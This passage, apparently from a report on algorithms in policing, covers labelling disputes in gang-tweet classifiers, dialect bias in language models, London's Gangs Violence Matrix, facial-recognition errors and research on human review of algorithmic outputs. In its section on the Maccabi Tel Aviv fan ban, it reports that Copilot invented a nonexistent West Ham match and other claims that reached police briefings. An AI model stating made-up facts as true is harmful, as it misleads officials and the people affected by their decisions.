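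The researchers then went through a tenth of the disputed tweets with the experts. The most common reason for disagreement was that an expert knew something about the person in the picture, such as their reputation, their gang, or whether they were now dead or in prison. Experts also recognised places, like a house where people sold drugs. Local knowledge could make a tweet look more or less aggressive. Experts saw some pictures as more aggressive because they knew that certain hand signs were insults to a particular gang. But they considered a raised middle finger neutral, while the students thought it was disrespectful.

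The computer scientists had blind spots too. They were puzzled by photographs of people holding handguns by the magazine, until they learned that an extended magazine was a status symbol and the pose showed it off.

Annotators disagreed most about aggression. At least one saw it in 457 tweets, but a majority saw it in only 185. For loss, the figures were 397 and 308. The researchers trained their classifier to flag any tweet that even one annotator had considered aggressive, so about 60% of its examples of aggression lacked majority support. They chose this rule because they wanted social workers to see anything that might matter, and a wasted visit from an outreach worker does little harm. If police used the same flags to decide whom to stop, one annotator's misreading could do far more harm.

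Even by this generous definition, only 48% of the combined text and picture model's aggression flags were correct, compared with 72% of its loss flags. In a simpler, text-only model, the middle finger emoji was the strongest sign of aggression. The model may have learned the students' interpretation of the gesture instead of the experts', though the researchers did not test this.

Agreement between annotators does not guarantee that their labels are right. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) used 4,936 tweets, 329 of them labelled "aggression". Where two annotators had labelled the same tweet, they agreed about aggression almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Young people from Barnes's neighbourhood or an adjacent one helped to settle the remaining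 disputes. Yet *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that when experts returned to the 329 tweets, knowing more about the people who had written them, they disputed 39 of the labels, or 12%.

In one difficult post, the poster swore at the state and the police drug unit, and included both a middle finger and a sad face. The experts labelled the post as loss because police had recently arrested someone the poster loved. Annotators could choose only one label, so the data did not record the poster's anger. A search for threatening words would miss 55 of the 329 aggressive tweets, because their aggression came from the context and not from any particular words.

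Zhong and colleagues also examined which words the classifier relied on. They hid one word at a time and measured how much the score for aggression changed:

$$I_i = y - y_{-i}$$

Here y is the score for the whole tweet, y₋ᵢ is the score with word i hidden, and Iᵢ is that word's influence. The classifier relied heavily on words such as "a" and "on" in at least 10% of the 419 tweets it flagged as aggressive. The researchers then inserted "on" into tweets where it sounded fairly natural. This changed the result from harmless to aggressive in about 5% of 800 altered tweets.

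To correct this, experts highlighted the words that made each tweet aggressive, and the researchers trained a new model to give those words more weight. In 69% of cases, up from 54%, the word that most influenced the model was one an expert had highlighted. But the overall score for classifying tweets rose only from 69.4 to 69.8 out of 100. A police force that asked only for that score would have thought the two models were equally good.

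These were small models, and a current language model is unlikely to have the same trouble with "on". Wrong labels are still a problem, however good the model is. If the test answers contain the students' mistakes, the model gains marks for repeating them and loses marks for interpreting a post correctly.

### When dialect changes the answer

In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working now. An official transcriber or a detective checking an alibi could easily get this wrong. When Taylor Jones and colleagues tested court reporters in Philadelphia on recordings of African American English, nearly a third of the transcriptions changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. A reviewer therefore needs to check the recording when a word matters, even if a person typed the transcript.

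Speech recognition has had similar problems. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large technology companies and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Current systems may do better, but a force should test the product it uses on the voices its officers hear.

Dialect can also affect software that classifies text by its meaning. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if the author was African American. Part of the cause was the human labels they were trained on. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

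Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King looked for a less obvious form of bias in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the person who wrote each one without mentioning race. In one test, the person was on trial for an unspecified crime, and the text was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. Since the text contained no evidence of a crime, the difference must have come from the language.

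GPT-4, one of the models in the study, usually described African Americans positively when the researchers asked about them directly. Asking a model whether it is prejudiced is therefore a poor test. The trials were artificial, though, and newer models have replaced all those tested, so the study's percentages do not apply to a system that police might buy now.

More recent results are mixed. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Minh Duc Bui and colleagues compared sentences in seven dialects with their standard German equivalents. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative qualities, and the bias grew when the researchers described someone as a dialect speaker. Telling Sap's human annotators about the dialect did help them, and the tasks were different, but a police force should not assume that telling a model will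 prevent misunderstanding.

Ljubiša Bojić and colleagues compared 33 people with several language models on 100 texts in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis of sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm* (2025). The models were about as reliable as people at judging sentiment and political leaning, and more consistent. Neither people nor models agreed much about sarcasm. A model may therefore be useful for sorting thousands of messages by subject or mood, but an officer still needs to read any message that could lead to an arrest.

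An analyst can test software for dialect bias without access to its code. She collects 50 real messages written in the dialect, asks a fluent speaker to rewrite them in standard English without changing the meaning, and runs both sets through the software. If the software flags more of the originals as threats, she has good evidence that it is reacting to the dialect.

### How a friendship becomes a gang link

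Network analysis software represents each person as a dot and each recorded contact as a line. It can rank people by how many lines they have, or by how often they lie on the shortest route between two others. Analysts often treat someone who ranks high on the second measure as a go-between.

In an invented example, two rival groups each contain six boys. Every boy has exchanged calls with the five others in his group, and a youth worker has called all 12. In a diagram of these calls, she has 12 lines and each boy has six. She is also on the shortest route between the boys in each of the 36 possible pairs across the two groups. The software correctly ranks her first on both measures, but an analyst who sees only the diagram might think she organises the groups, when she is trying to stop them fighting.

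A line between two people in a network diagram does not show why they talk. They may be brothers, or one may be paying a debt because he is afraid of the other. Some lines result from whom the police choose to stop. If officers stop three cousins walking home together, the record may link them as associates, which can start a feedback loop of further stops.

London's Metropolitan Police used associations like these in the Gangs Violence Matrix, a database it set up in 2012 after the previous year's riots. Police could add someone as a gang member without a conviction if reliable intelligence from more than one source supported it. After officers had decided that someone belonged to a gang, a scoring system used records of violence and other intelligence to rate that person red, amber or green.

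Amnesty International UK campaigned against the database, and its 2018 report *Trapped in the Matrix* describes police using social media, music videos and friendships as signs of gang membership. In October 2017 the database contained 3,806 people, about 40% of whom had a harm score of zero. About 78% of the people listed were Black, compared with 27% of those whom police held responsible for serious youth violence. One would expect this gap if police treated features of young Black Londoners' culture as evidence of gangs, but it does not prove that any particular entry was wrong, since gang membership and youth violence are different things.

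Music is especially easy to misinterpret. Drill is a style of rap whose lyrics often describe violence and sometimes refer to real rivals. In 2022, the Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review an Instagram clip of a drill track, "Secrets Not Safe" by Chinx (OS). Meta removed the clip as a veiled threat because it referred to a shooting in 2017. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, reversed the removal because it found too little evidence of a credible threat. Figures obtained by the board show that the force asked platforms to review music 286 times in one year. All the requests concerned drill, and platforms removed the content in 255 cases. Some of those tracks may have been dangerous, but the number of removals does not show how many.

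In November 2018, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, found that the database had a legitimate purpose but the force had seriously breached that law in running it. The records did not clearly distinguish victims from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people who were no longer on the official one. Police also shared information too widely, including about people they considered low risk. In Newham, the council circulated an unredacted list of 203 people, and photographs of it later appeared on Snapchat. Some people on the list became victims of violence that year, although the commissioner could not say whether the leak was the cause.

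A 2018 review for the Mayor of London found that people offended less after police added them to the database. The database may not have caused the drop. Police tend to add people who have recently been offending more than usual, and many of them would probably have offended less afterwards anyway.

In 2022, the force settled a legal challenge by accepting that it had run the database unlawfully, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people it had rated low risk. It closed the database in February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which is supposed to select people based on violence rather than gang membership. A reviewer should still check whether a person's score depends on what they did or who they know.

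### The match that never took place

The best-documented case involving text from a language model is the ban on fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv attending a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council's safety advisory group, which included councillors, heard evidence from the police when it considered whether away fans should attend. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, set out preliminary findings about that evidence in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds important details.

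West Midlands Police had good reason to consider the match high risk. In early September, they received intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". The force initially planned for away fans to attend. On 1 October, an officer met Dutch police to discuss the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email. After the meeting and a review of Dutch reports, the force decided it did not want away fans to attend.

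On 7 October, officers briefed the safety group in person. Cooke found no important inaccuracy in the briefing apart from a discrepancy about burned flags. The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale on 9 October, and the gold commander, the senior officer in overall charge, replied the next day with a letter that contained inaccurate claims about Amsterdam. On 16 October, the group met and advised that Maccabi should receive no tickets. Officers did not repeat the inaccurate claims at that meeting, but Cooke points out that commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

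After strong public criticism, the chair asked for the evidence in writing. On 24 October, eight days after the advice to exclude the fans, police gave the group a report that mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023. No such match had taken place. It was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed:

| Claim in the report of 24 October | What Cooke's inspectors found |
|---|---|
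| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | The match did not exist |
| Police in Amsterdam deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | Police had combined several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
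| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, though others damaged vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

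The imaginary match came from Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December and 6 January that AI was not responsible, and the second time he blamed a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not meant to mislead it but should have found out sooner.

The West Ham match, the best-known example of false information from AI in this case, cannot have influenced the advice of 16 October because it first appeared in the later report. But the committee saw confidential evidence that some of the claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, and it traced part of the 10 October letter to an AI search. It did not identify every such claim. False information from AI may therefore have influenced commanders before the ban.

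Officers made other mistakes without any obvious help from software. The force's own records listed about 2,000 police in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris, and Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". A ban on Copilot would have prevented the mistake about the West Ham match, but probably not this one.

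Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected both the recommendation and the way police argued for it. The force contacted Dutch police but apparently not police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. In its evidence to the safety group, it said much more about the danger the fans posed than the danger they faced. Dutch police had said they never wanted Maccabi back in Amsterdam, but that statement could mislead on its own. They later explained that the reason was disorder by both the fans and local people.

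Police also consulted local Jewish representatives too late, after recommending the ban. The force said it had wanted to respect religious holidays, but Cooke thought it had missed opportunities before and during them. Police did speak to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for the local community and that a ban would feel like an attack on it. Yet on 7 October, officers told the safety group that Jewish community groups were among those with concerns about the match. The committee noted that local residents might have challenged the police's view of the fans.

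The force had people who could have checked the written report, but some of the material bypassed its intelligence staff, and the intelligence commander for the match did not help prepare it. The safety group did not challenge the police account either, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

Neither Cooke nor the committee found evidence that antisemitism motivated the recommendation. The errors also don't prove that away fans should have attended, since the threats against them might have justified keeping them away. But the police would then have had to explain that they were protecting the fans, instead of blaming them. In The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders*, David Toube of the Jewish Leadership Council said that using false information against the fans had greatly damaged the community's trust in the police.

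The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is still investigating. On 26 August 2026, it announced that Guildford, a senior officer, and a staff member might have committed gross misconduct, and that two other officers were under investigation for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. The IOPC also said the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban, but the report could only have helped to keep it in place.

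In October, the IOPC warned that police staff could commit misconduct by accident if they did not know the rules for using AI. The committee had seen evidence that the use of Copilot in Birmingham was unauthorised.

### Questioning a summary before acting on it

In another invented case, a language model summarises 300 posts for a sergeant: "The Eastfield group plans to gather on Saturday. Posts indicate an intention to retaliate." She is considering an order to disperse anyone who turns up.

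She should begin by asking for the original source of the second sentence. It rests on two items, a post with a line from a drill track and an intelligence report that quotes the same post. The summary presented them as separate evidence, but the post is the only source. If she could find no source, she would have to remove the sentence, however plausible it sounded. Checking a fixture list would have shown the West Ham match in a minute.

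Next, the sergeant needs someone who might read the post differently, such as a local youth worker. She should remove names where possible, since the check could otherwise spread an accusation, and show him the post before telling him what the software concluded, so that he can form his own view. He recognises the lyric and says that the dead boy used to play the track constantly. She should still ask a second person, because local people have loyalties and grudges too, and the Chicago experts sometimes saw more aggression than the students did.

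The sergeant then looks for evidence that no retaliation is planned. The software selected posts about retaliation because an officer had asked for signs of it. She searches again for the same Saturday and finds that the boy's mother has booked a hall and invited people from both groups. She could ask the model to argue that the gathering is peaceful, but she would have to check its sources for that answer too.

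Nobody has spoken to the mother. A councillor has told police that "the community is worried", but he has not met her and does not speak for her, just as the charity in Birmingham did not speak for local Jewish residents. If police cannot reach her before Saturday, the briefing should say so and should not present the councillor's opinion as the family's.

The sergeant may still be concerned, because a mourner can quote a song and mean it as a threat. She could ask whether the mother wants officers nearby and tell the officers to watch for anyone arriving with a weapon. But she no longer has a good reason to break up the gathering.

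## How well human reviewers catch errors

The sergeant in the Eastfield example had a few days to trace her sources, and someone who recognised the song. Many reviewers have neither. Researchers can't measure how often reviewers catch mistakes unless they know when the software was wrong, and police records seldom contain that information. The 95% acceptance rate in Spain's VioGén system, for instance, does not show how many of the accepted scores were wrong. Researchers have also tested very few police officers, so some of the best evidence comes from judges and child-welfare staff.

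### How police respond to advice they disagree with

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an online test that Dutch police officers took in 2021, based on a system the Dutch police were developing. Each officer read about up to three crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a map showed two places where the officer could intercept the offenders, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place most would choose. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the thieves to leave by motorway, so the advice matched their judgement if it sent them to the motorway entrance and conflicted with it if it sent them to the other place.

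In the experiment's 2×2 design, the advice either matched or conflicted with officers' judgement and came with or without a short explanation. Officers saw one of the four versions at random. Of about 400 officers invited, 124 completed at least one scenario, producing 294 decisions for analysis.

Officers' trust averaged about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the advice matched their judgement and 4.9 when it conflicted, a statistically significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect on trust. In the robbery case, the explanation for the less popular place was that the suspects could not then flee into the neighbouring town. This is a reasonable argument, but reasons like it did little to persuade officers. A larger study might find a small effect, or a different kind of explanation might work better.

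Selten and colleagues concluded that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already think. The evidence is stronger for "trust" than for "follow". Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but the paper does not compare how often officers followed matching and conflicting advice. Its regression gives the chance of following the advice at a trust rating of T:

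$$P(\text{follow}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.905 - 0.243T}}$$

At the average trust ratings, this is about 59% for matching advice and 57% for conflicting advice. The real gap may be much wider, since an officer can generally trust the software and still refuse to go to what looks like the wrong place. The experiment also had no right answer, so an officer who rejected the advice may have been showing confirmation bias or may have had knowledge of robbers that the software lacked.

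*Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 182 police captains who were training for promotion in Bogotá, Colombia. About a quarter had just come from commanding a station, a job that includes assigning patrols. The captains saw pairs of invented neighbourhoods, with the number of reported crimes and the reporting rate for each, and had to choose the one with more crime. Each choice had a right answer, and the captains could win $5 if they were right on a randomly chosen decision.

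The task required the same calculation as the Northside and Southside example. A neighbourhood with 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75%, for instance, had fewer crimes (160) than one with 100 reports and a rate of 50% (200). The captains were right 78% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 42% of the time when it had less crime, which is worse than random guessing.

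Captains who had answered both questions in a maths test correctly still lost 29 percentage points of accuracy when reporting rates mattered, so poor arithmetic was not the main reason. Before one decision, the researchers let captains choose one free fact to see alongside the number of reports, and 37% chose something other than the reporting rate, such as the residents' average age. Showing these captains the rate more prominently later did not improve their accuracy. Others seem to have understood the problem but skipped the calculation when it was difficult. Among the 16% who used the on-screen calculator, the loss of accuracy was about 28 points smaller.

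For the last six decisions, the researchers gave some captains recommendations from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates, gave others recommendations from one that ignored them, and gave a third group no help. The captains knew which kind of algorithm they had. On pairs where reporting rates reversed the order, the correcting algorithm was right 78% of the time and the other only 13%, yet neither significantly changed the captains' average accuracy. The captains who most needed the correction, those who had often neglected reporting rates earlier, overrode the correcting algorithm in 68% of these decisions but the other algorithm in only 20%. Captains who had done better earlier overrode the correcting algorithm less often than the other one.

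That 68% probably comes from only about 30 captains, since the researchers divided the sample into three groups and then in half. The paper is a preliminary draft. The day before testing began, the researchers also changed the plan they had filed with the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record experiments in advance, to include seven decisions with an algorithm instead of six. The fall in accuracy from 78% to 42% is more reliable because it is large and uses the whole sample. In practice, captains also know their districts, which could help them notice missing reports or make them too sure of a mistaken view.

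### Child-welfare staff and judges

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. Seeing a risk score improved the workers' predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone and were poor at judging when it was wrong. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) recounts that people shown the score were more likely to predict higher risk for Black defendants, although an earlier online experiment by other researchers found that race did not affect people's predictions. Online workers have no training in the job and see only a short profile of each defendant. Their mistakes suggest that people may struggle to combine a score with a few facts, but they do not show how well a detective with a full case file would do.

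A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study trained staff making real decisions. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Some high-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close these without an investigation. The county later discovered that some of the database queries behind the scores had been wrongly returning zeros, so staff had seen the wrong score for some families.

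*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports to the hotline. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others, evidently because something in the call or the records had worried them. Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label.

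Staff therefore caught some errors but missed many. They investigated more than half the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with about 45% of cases overall. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so many mistakes did little harm. The "right" score was also only an estimate of risk, which the researchers partly addressed by looking at what happened after the investigations. When the displayed score was too low, social workers opened a case for more than half the families they investigated, compared with 15% of other families with similar displayed scores. This suggests the hotline staff had noticed real problems, although the social workers may have been influenced by the same information.

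De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff succeeded because they had heard the call, had the time and access to look up the correct records themselves, and had done the job before the software arrived. New staff who have always had a score might be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

In another child-protection experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), staff could see risk scores for only some of the children referred to them. The tool reduced racial disparities in later harm among children with low scores. Although this result covers only part of the sample, it suggests that a score can be useful even when staff do not simply follow it.

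Judges have often ignored risk scores. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score meant to help judges find people convicted of non-violent felonies who could safely avoid prison. Judges changed some sentences because of it, but the researchers detected no fall in imprisonment or reoffending. One reason was that being young raised a person's risk score, while many judges saw youth as a reason for leniency. Racial disparities grew in the courts that seemed to use the score most.

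According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, disparities in bail decisions grew in Kentucky because judges in whiter counties followed the software's recommendations more closely, and because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Judges also make mistakes without the software. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, estimated judges' wrongful detention rates at 39.7% for white defendants and 51.4% for Black defendants. These figures depend on a statistical model because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

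Judges also differ in how well they override algorithms. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared American bail judges' overrides with an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, whom an average for all the judges would have hidden, did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

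Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI and judicial decisions and concluded that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found that judges often override the assessments, but found limited evidence about when overriding helps. Most of the studies they reviewed are American. They warned against treating a tool's accuracy as evidence that it will improve decisions, because a judge can disregard an accurate tool.

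The comparison with judges only partly applies to police. A judge may accept that a young defendant is likely to reoffend and still choose a shorter sentence, so an override is not always a disagreement about the facts. An officer deciding whether a photograph shows the right man has no such reason to reject a correct answer. Judges can also hear from a defence lawyer before they decide, whereas a suspect is usually absent when a detective reviews a match. The Allegheny staff are a closer comparison for an analyst checking risk scores at a desk, but a much poorer one for an officer on the street with a few seconds to decide.

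### Matching faces

Face matching is a good test of reviewers because two images either show the same person or don't. Researchers can choose pairs of photographs for which they know the answer, and officers can often establish someone's identity after a stop.

In 2014, David White and colleagues tested how well Australian passport officers could match photographs to the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and those with many years of experience were no more accurate than newer ones. Most people recognise friends easily even in a bad photograph, and may assume they are as good with strangers.

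The following year, White and others tested a task closer to police work, in which people decided whether the person they were looking for appeared in a list of similar faces produced by software. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better, but specialist facial examiners beat both groups by about 20 percentage points. The task is hard because the software has already removed the people who look obviously different.

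In 2018, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that specialist examiners did much better than students, and that combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. The examiners had months to compare 20 pairs of photographs and could use their usual tools, so their results do not apply to an ordinary officer glancing at a phone.

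Other experiments have shown that seeing a computer's answer first influences people's judgment. Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same or different. Correct labels improved people's decisions and wrong labels made them worse, even though everyone could see both faces. This means a reviewer who sees "match" on the screen is not comparing the faces independently.

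The best-known field evidence about police reviewers comes from London, where Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. The software produced 42 matches that they could assess. Operators judged 26 of these credible enough to act on, but officers lost four of the people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, 14 of whom had been misidentified.

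| Stage of the London trials | Matches |
|---|---|
| Produced by the software | 42 |
| Rejected by operators | 16 |
| Judged credible | 26 |
| Lost in the crowd | 4 |
| Stopped and correctly matched | 8 |
| Stopped and wrongly matched | 14 |

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites this result as evidence that police trust the software too much, because operators judged matches to be correct at about three times the actual rate (26 of 42, compared with 8 of 42). The criticism is fair, but the operators' checks may still have helped. Officers confirmed 19% of all the software's matches as correct, compared with 36% of those that led to a stop. Nobody verified the 16 rejected matches, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. An officer may also stop someone to settle a doubt, without being convinced that the match is right.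 Even with the check, most of the people stopped had been wrongly matched and had to prove who they were.

The software has improved a lot since then. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported 2,077 alerts from more than three million faces and counted 10 as false, so by the force's own figures over 99% of alerts were correct. Eight of the 10 false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure ethnic differences reliably, but the National Physical Laboratory, which tests measurement technology for the British government, has compared error rates using much larger samples.

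In 2023, the laboratory tested the live system used in London and South Wales. At the threshold it recommended, it found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, where the software accepts weaker resemblances, Black people had more false matches. A police force can therefore make its system less fair by lowering the threshold.

A later test, published in December 2025, found a far larger problem in the software used to search the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs from across the United Kingdom. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

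Suppose police run 10,000 such searches for Black people and 10,000 for white people. At those rates, the software would return false candidates in 550 searches for Black people and 4 for white people. A reviewer who rejects nine out of ten false candidates in both groups would let through 55 wrong matches for Black people, and probably none or one for white people. So a reviewer with no racial bias can reduce errors without reducing the inequality between the groups. In practice the inequality may grow, because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own.

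Police chiefs had raised the threshold in 2024 after learning of the problem, then reversed the decision when forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. When the test results came out, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias, and that a trained user and an investigating officer visually checked every possible match from the old one.

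### Wrongful arrests after a human check

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. An investigator had run an image of the thief's face from a blurry security video through facial recognition software, which returned 243 photographs ranked by similarity. Williams's old driving licence photo was ninth. The investigator chose it as the best match, but the report sent to Detroit warned that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. Police then showed six photographs to a security contractor for the shop. She picked out Williams, but she had only seen the thief in the same video.

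At least two people checked the match to Williams before his arrest, and both made the error worse. The first chose his photograph over eight that the software had ranked as more similar. The second appeared to confirm the match without adding new evidence, which a detective could have found by asking where Williams was at the time of the theft.

This problem can occur even when the witness saw the crime. Software searches for people who look like the offender, so it may find an innocent person who resembles him more closely than anyone an officer would have chosen by hand. If police put that person in a line-up with five others, the witness will naturally choose the lookalike. That choice then seems to confirm the software's match, but both rest on the same resemblance.

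Detroit police repeated the mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition search and an identification by the victim. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly followed one.

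Other American police forces have made similar errors. In January 2025, The Washington Post counted eight known wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches, and found 15 police departments that had arrested people without independent evidence to support a match. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition search and an identification by the victim. Officers could have noticed the mismatch without any skill at comparing faces, because Williams was, according to The New York Times, about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

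Known cases cannot provide an error rate because nobody has a full count of the arrests that follow these searches, and some people may never learn that software led police to them. The known cases do show how checks fail. In each one, police relied on resemblance when they could have used some fact outside the photograph.

### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Green examined 41 laws, official guides and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having somebody approve every output. Fourteen emphasise that the human has discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers other relevant information.

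He argues that research does not support any of these safeguards. People who are free to override algorithms usually do so in the wrong cases. Explanations often fail to help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Even after training and instructions to verify the output, people rely on it too much. Algorithms also draw attention to whatever they measure, so a judge who sees a risk score may give more weight to risk without realising it.

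Agencies usually buy an algorithm because they believe it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green thinks finding those mistakes is harder than making the prediction.

The Allegheny staff are the clearest counterexample, and Green acknowledges them. They only needed to notice when a record was wrong or a caller had described something that the score left out, not to predict better than the software across thousands of cases. The Swiss officer who rejected a burglary alert after reading the case file could also check something that the software had got wrong or never received.

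Green's argument is stronger where the reviewer has no such information. A passport officer looking at a list of similar faces has the same images as the software and may be worse at comparing them. The Colombian captains had the reporting rates but often failed to use them. Telling these people to be more careful is unlikely to be enough, and a legal right to override does not improve their judgment.

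He also argues that if officials would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is sensible when an algorithm is known to be poor, such as one that produces far more false matches for Black people. But even a good system can receive a wrong record or break down without anyone noticing. In Allegheny, the county could not have fixed the faulty scores before it knew about the problem, and in the meantime its staff kept some children from being overlooked.

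Green also objects that human oversight can make a bad system seem safe and shift blame to junior staff. After Robert Williams's arrest, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy". The investigators had made serious mistakes, but the department had chosen to use software that the chief acknowledged was wrong about 96% of the time. The Home Office's reliance on visual checks in 2025 raises a similar concern, because such checks could not be expected to remove a hundredfold difference in false matches.

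Evidence from Allegheny, the specialist facial examiners and the best bail judges suggests that some people can catch an algorithm's errors under some conditions, but a police force would be mistaken to assume this of its own officers without testing them. How much human review can improve is an open empirical question, according to Green, who would require agencies to produce evidence that it works before they adopt an algorithm.

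### Why people trust software both too much and too little

Some of these reviewers accepted wrong outputs, while others rejected good ones. The Colombian captains who neglected reporting rates did both. They followed the algorithm that made the same mistake and overrode the one that corrected it. Viewed alone, the first group of decisions would look like automation bias, and the second like algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Both patterns came from the captains' belief that more reports mean more crime.

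The type of question matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where there is an answer to discover. Most studies of algorithm aversion involve forecasts of what people will do. Police may have relied so heavily on face matches, while judges often override risk scores, partly because a match looks like a fact about the present and people know that a prediction about a person might be wrong.

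Outside information can make an override better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference between a machine's prediction and a person's like this:

$$\widehat{Y}_M = f(X) \qquad \widehat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

The machine's prediction depends only on the recorded facts. A human reviewer can also use facts the machine lacks, but is affected by noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner in court. Review improves a prediction when the reviewer has relevant extra facts and uses them. Without such facts, a reviewer can still correct the machine's misuse of the recorded ones, as the better Colombian captains did, but may otherwise only add noise. Extra facts also help only if someone looks for them, as the imaginary West Ham match showed.

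The reviewer also needs time. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complicated tasks increase reliance on software. The hotline staff could open a family's records before deciding, but an operator in London had to decide before the person walked out of sight. Fussey and Murray observed that officers tended to presume they should intervene. But time alone is not enough. Detroit police arrested Williams more than a year after the theft, so they had plenty of time to check where he had been.

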